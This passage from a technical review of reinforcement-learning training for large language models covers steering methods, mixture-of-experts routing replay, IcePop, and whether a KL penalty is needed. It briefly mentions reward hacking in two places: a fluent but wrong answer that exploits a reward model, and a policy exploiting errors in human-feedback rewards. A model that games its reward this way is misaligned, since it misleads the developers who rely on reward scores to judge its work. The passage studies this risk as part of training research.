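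MISVO also takes more time and memory than best-of-N. For 256 responses from the smallest model, best-of-N took 24 seconds per prompt, AISP 43 and MISVO 49. For Gemma, best-of-N took 79 seconds, AISP 196 and MISVO 167. MISVO's peak memory was about three times that of best-of-N, at 38.8 GB compared with 12.2 GB for Gemma. Best-of-N could have drawn about twice as many responses in the time MISVO took. If rewards were Gaussian, that would raise the expected best score by only about 0.2 standard deviations, so MISVO might still score higher, but the paper does not compare the methods at equal time.

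### A target out of reach, and oversteering

Steering may miss the tilted target because it has a limited number of coordinates, and also because both methods use one vector per position, whatever the model has written before it. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each equally likely to be a or b, and only "aa" and "bb" earn a reward of 1. Steering cannot make the second token copy the first. At $\beta=0.5$ or above, the best steered policy is the reference itself. At $\beta=0.25$, the best steered policy gives one correct answer a probability of 96% and the other almost nothing, while the tilted target gives each 49%. Reverse KL drops a correct answer here only because the steered policy cannot reach the target.

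Steering at inference never changes the weights, so instability in the search spoils only the response to one prompt. The search can fail to make progress, as when Kanai and colleagues set $\lambda$ too low and the average reward of AISP's samples stopped rising. It can also push the pre-logits so far from their usual values that the text degrades, which Entesari and colleagues call oversteering. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the average reward of AISP's samples fell in later rounds, while MISVO's kept rising.

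Returning the best response found so far hides such a decline, because a bad late round cannot lower the final score. MISVO's responses were about as varied in wording and as close to the prompt's topic as those from best-of-N. But the measures of variety and topic count repeated phrases and compare the general meaning of prompt and response, so they would not detect a fluent answer that is wrong or exploits the reward model.

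## What large training runs used

Most of the experiments so far used models of at most 30 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models seldom publish controlled comparisons, but their technical reports describe the methods they used. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) traced which published methods had been added to seven open-source training frameworks by October 2026, then read 13 technical reports to see which of those methods developers had used.

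Pan began with 6,939 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 whose titles or abstracts mention language models and reinforcement learning. Pan then took every one of these that reports on an open-weight model with at least 100 billion parameters. This selection leaves out Qwen3 and at least five other large models because their reports mention reinforcement learning only in the body. Pan's checklist had 13 methods, each of which at least three frameworks include. The table shows eight of them.

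| Method | Frameworks, of 7 | Reports that name it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 5 | 3 |
| Dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose responses all earn the same reward | 6 | 2, plus a variant |
| Masked importance sampling | 6 | 1, plus its source and a variant |
| CISPO | 6 | 1, plus its source |
| GSPO | 7 | 1 |
| DAPO's raised upper clip | 7 | 1, and another team tried and dropped it |
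| Truncated importance sampling | 6 | None, though one team tried it |
| Reuse of the generator's expert routes | 5 | A variant only |

Developers of four models removed the KL term, which makes that change more common than any method in the table.

These counts do not show that a method caused a model's success. As Pan notes, they include only what authors chose to report, and OpenAI's gpt-oss report gives no detail. Developers rarely report failed runs, and they usually change many things at once. A missing KL penalty may not reflect a decision, since TRL, one of the seven frameworks, sets the coefficient to zero by default.

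*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the model's gains to better training data and environments. The training procedure was standard and stayed the same throughout, so the result cannot show how much the procedure contributed.

### Why mixture-of-experts models are harder to stabilise

Twelve of the 13 models are mixture-of-experts models. Each of their expert layers has a small network called a router, which scores the layer's subnetworks, or experts, to select which ones process each token. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses six of the 384 routed experts in each layer for each token.

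Suppose two experts are close to the cutoff for selection, with scores of 2.001 and 2.000, and only one place is left. A rounding error of 0.002 can swap them, sending the token through different weights, whereas in a dense model an error of that size would change the output only slightly. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which documents a training framework, explains that such swaps can happen independently at every layer and for every token. In a model with 60 expert layers and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a swap at each, about 6% of tokens would have at least one swap.

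Weight updates change the routes too. Zheng and colleagues separate the two effects by splitting the importance ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^{\rm train}}{\pi^{\rm gen}_{\rm old}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\rm train}_{\rm old}}{\pi^{\rm gen}_{\rm old}}}_{\text{mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\rm train}}{\pi^{\rm train}_{\rm old}}}_{\text{age of the samples}}.$$

The superscripts show which program computes the probability, and "old" marks the weights that generated the samples. In a mixture-of-experts model, both factors can change sharply when a token is routed to different experts, even if the weights have barely changed.

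Routing can also destabilise pretraining. When DeepSeek pretrained the models in *DeepSeek-V4*, spikes in the loss coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Whenever a spike occurred, the software rolled training back a few steps and temporarily chose experts using slightly older weights.

### Reusing expert routes

To stabilise reward training in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek uses routing replay, as in the DPPO experiments. The training program reuses the generator's choice of experts. DeepSeek has done this since the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324 and calls it crucial for stability. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls the same technique the most important of the stability changes specific to mixture-of-experts models.

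This version, called rollout routing replay (R3), comes from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). An older version, R2, records the routes when the training program recomputes the old probabilities. R2 therefore removes only the route changes that weight updates cause, so it has no effect when there is one update per batch. R3 also removes the route changes that come from using two programs.

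Both versions introduce a bias because training improves a policy with fixed routes, but the model chooses its own routes when it next generates text. *PR2* (2026) adds that recorded routes go out of date as the router learns. It bounds the resulting gradient error and proposes predicting how the routes will change. Developers do not always use replay. R3 is on in several mixture-of-experts recipes in *Miles v0.1*, but off in its reference run for GLM-5.2.

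### The Qwen team's 30-billion-parameter experiments

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, ran the most thorough test of these methods. Their theory starts from the approximation behind the policy-improvement bound, which replaces the product of a response's importance ratios with a sum. Writing each ratio as $1+\delta_t$ gives

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t,$$

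and the gradient of the right-hand side is the token-level one. In a response of 1,000 tokens with every $\delta_t$ equal to 0.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. If every $\delta_t$ is 0.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation is only 2.

The ratio here compares the current policy's probabilities in the training program with the generator's probabilities, so it includes both the mismatch between the two programs and the age of the samples. Leaving out the mismatch factor, or dividing each response's loss by its length, breaks the approximation.

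The test used a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, 4,096 mathematics problems, right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. Each gradient step used 1,024 responses. The trainer ran at 16-bit precision and the generator at 8-bit, a mismatch intended to make the test severe.

The comparison with LGPO showed that the importance ratio was essential with one update per batch, and entropy fell sharply without it. Dividing by length kept training stable but lowered accuracy. R3 reduced the KL divergence between the two programs but did not improve accuracy, and it did not prevent the collapse without the ratio. Routing was therefore not the only harmful part of the mismatch.

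With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early if either clipping or routing replay was missing. R2 worked better than R3 with two updates, but R3 worked better with four or eight, where R2 could not keep training stable. Zheng and colleagues suggest that R2 works better when samples are fresh because it leaves the first update unbiased, and that R3's closer match between the programs matters more as the samples age. The stable runs reached similar peak accuracy regardless of the number of updates per batch.

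The original R3 paper reported gains with one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues point out that that paper's runs lasted at most 180 steps and used 16-bit generation. DeepSeek strongly endorses route reuse, which is consistent with the Qwen results because DeepSeek splits each large batch into several updates.

### Masking divergent failures

Reusing routes does not help with a response that the policy has since moved away from. *DeepSeek-V3.2* removes such a response from the reward part of the loss if it has a negative advantage and

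$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_{\rm old}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}>\delta.$$

The old probabilities come directly from the generator, so the test accounts for both the mismatch and the weight updates. The test is equivalent to dropping a failed response when the geometric mean of its importance ratios falls below $e^{-\delta}$.

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05 and every token in a failed response of 1,000 tokens has become 6% less likely. The average log-ratio of old to new probability is 0.062, so the mask drops the response, although PPO's usual clip would leave every token alone. If only one token changes, falling in probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the average is 0.0002 and the mask keeps the response. The mask can therefore catch a broad shift across a response that PPO's clip misses because it acts only on large changes in single tokens.

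DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would now be unlikely to make can mislead it. This fits the results of two other papers: *ARLArena* and Qi and colleagues also stabilised training by blocking some of the penalties. DeepSeek says its mask stabilised some otherwise unstable training set-ups, but gives no measurements.

### IcePop

IcePop, which the Ling Team at Inclusion AI introduced in *Every Step Evolves* (2025), applies a mask to the mismatch itself. For each token it computes

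$$k=\frac{\pi^{\rm train}_{\rm old}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^{\rm gen}_{\rm old}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

and multiplies the token's usual clipped GRPO term by $k$ if $k$ lies between 0.5 and 5, and by zero otherwise. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.020 and the training program gives it 0.012, the token stays with a weight of 0.6. If the training program gives it 0.008, the ratio is 0.4 and the token drops out. Truncated importance sampling would keep both tokens, since it only caps large ratios. The lower bound removes tokens that the generator overrates and therefore samples too often.

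The Ling Team compared the methods on a 17-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The model's AIME 2025 score started at 63%. IcePop raised it by more than 14% and finished with a relative lead of about 6% over truncated importance sampling. The team then used IcePop to train Ring-1T, which has a trillion parameters, about 50 billion of them active for each token. With ordinary GRPO, Ring-1T's gradient norm and the gap between the two programs rose rapidly. After the team applied IcePop, the gap shrank and training became stable. The team acknowledges that IcePop does not remove the underlying numerical differences.

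Ring-1T's reward training used a KL coefficient of zero throughout, including in a final stage of learning from human feedback. The reward in that stage could contain errors, and a KL penalty might have kept the policy from exploiting them.

### Ring-Zero with and without a KL penalty

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the penalty in *Ring-Zero*. They also trained a trillion-parameter model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, but began reward training from a pretrained model, with no supervised examples of reasoning. Because such a model gives the first steps of a worked solution very low probability, they used CISPO, which never removes a token from the update, and capped the importance ratio at 5.

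The first stage of reward training used a KL penalty with $\beta=0.0001$, the K3 estimator and a reference policy that was replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps. The maximum response length rose from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The original pretrained model was then fine-tuned on the trained policy's shorter correct answers, and this also narrowed the gap between the programs. The second stage of reward training had no KL penalty. Accuracy on AIME 2026 was 84.2% after the first stage, 88.1% after the fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second stage.

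Tang and colleagues ran their comparisons on a 104-billion-parameter model because of the cost. Without the KL penalty, the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities grew without limit, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, the difference stayed under control and the reward rose steadily.

This effect is surprising because the penalty is ten times weaker than the one in the LGPO controls, which already hardly limited the final policy, and replacing the reference loosens the limit further. The penalty must therefore have worked by changing the path of training. With K3 in the loss, the penalty's average pull on a rare token becomes comparable to the reward's only when the policy gives the token about one ten-thousandth of its reference probability. That might be just enough to stop useful tokens from disappearing, but the experiments do not test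 this explanation.

A separate comparison looked at how to compute the importance ratio:

| Ratio | Result |
|---|---|
| Generator's probabilities only | Collapse within about 800 steps |
| Generator's probabilities only, with IcePop | Collapse at about 2,700 steps |
| Training program's current probability divided by the generator's old one | Stable |

The ratio in the last row is the one that follows from the Qwen team's argument, so two groups reached the same correction independently. The IcePop result is harder to interpret. The published version of IcePop measures the weight update with the training program's probabilities, but Tang and colleagues added IcePop to a baseline that used only the generator's probabilities. Their comparison may therefore understate how well the original method works.

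They call the ratio correction and the KL penalty together the most critical factor for stability. However, they do not report results for all four combinations, with and without each, so it is unclear how much the penalty adds once the ratio is correct.

### When the KL penalty was needed

The table compares the main runs. "Updates" means gradient updates per batch of samples.

| Model | Starting point | Updates | KL penalty | Result |
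|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-2.5-flash-Zero, 104B | Pretrained | 8 or 16 | None | Collapse |
| Ring-2.5-flash-Zero, 104B | Pretrained | 8 or 16 | 0.0001 | Stable |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, first stage | Pretrained | 8 or 16 | 0.0001 | Stable |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, second stage | Fine-tuned | 8 or 16 | None | Stable |
| Ring-1T | Fine-tuned | Not stated | None | Stable with IcePop |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Fine-tuned | 1 to 8 | None | Stable with the right corrections |

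Model size does not explain the conflict, since trillion-parameter models trained stably both with and without a penalty. The starting point fits the results better. Every stable run without a penalty in this table began from a fine-tuned model, and the one that collapsed began from a pretrained model. But the Ring-Zero runs also used CISPO, which learned fastest and was the least stable of the four algorithms that Tang and colleagues compared, so the table cannot separate the effect of the starting point from that of the algorithm.

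Old samples increase the need for some restraint, though not necessarily a KL penalty. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, small models trained on old samples became unstable without a KL penalty. The Qwen team kept training stable with up to eight updates per batch by using clipping and R3 instead. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) reports five runs that used samples from weights a few versions old, CISPO with ratios capped at 4, and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. These runs trained only small LoRA adapters, which may itself limit how far the model can move.

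A short run that succeeds without a penalty is weak evidence that a longer one would. In the Ring-Zero ratio comparison, the baseline collapsed within about 800 steps, but IcePop didn't fail until about step 2,700, so it would have looked stable in a 1,000-step test.

There is less evidence on how the type of reward affects the need for a KL penalty. Keeping the policy near its starting point matters less when the reward comes from a reliable check than when it comes from a fallible reward model. This is consistent with DeepSeek's finding that results in mathematics are sometimes better with a weak penalty or none. Ring-1T also omitted the penalty in its human-feedback stage, where rewards are less reliable, but there was no comparison run with a penalty.

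In some runs, developers dropped the penalty for a practical reason. *T1* (2026), a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal, replays the generator's routes for the policy, while the frozen reference model computes its own. The two could then give different probabilities even if their weights were identical, and the KL terms would penalise the policy for the difference. The developers turned those terms off for this reason, so their choice is little evidence of whether a penalty with matching routes would have helped.

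A direct test would be to train the same pretrained mixture-of-experts model with and without the KL penalty for several thousand steps. Every run would use the full ratio correction and matching expert routes. Repeating this test with a learned reward would show whether the penalty protects against reward errors as well as collapse.
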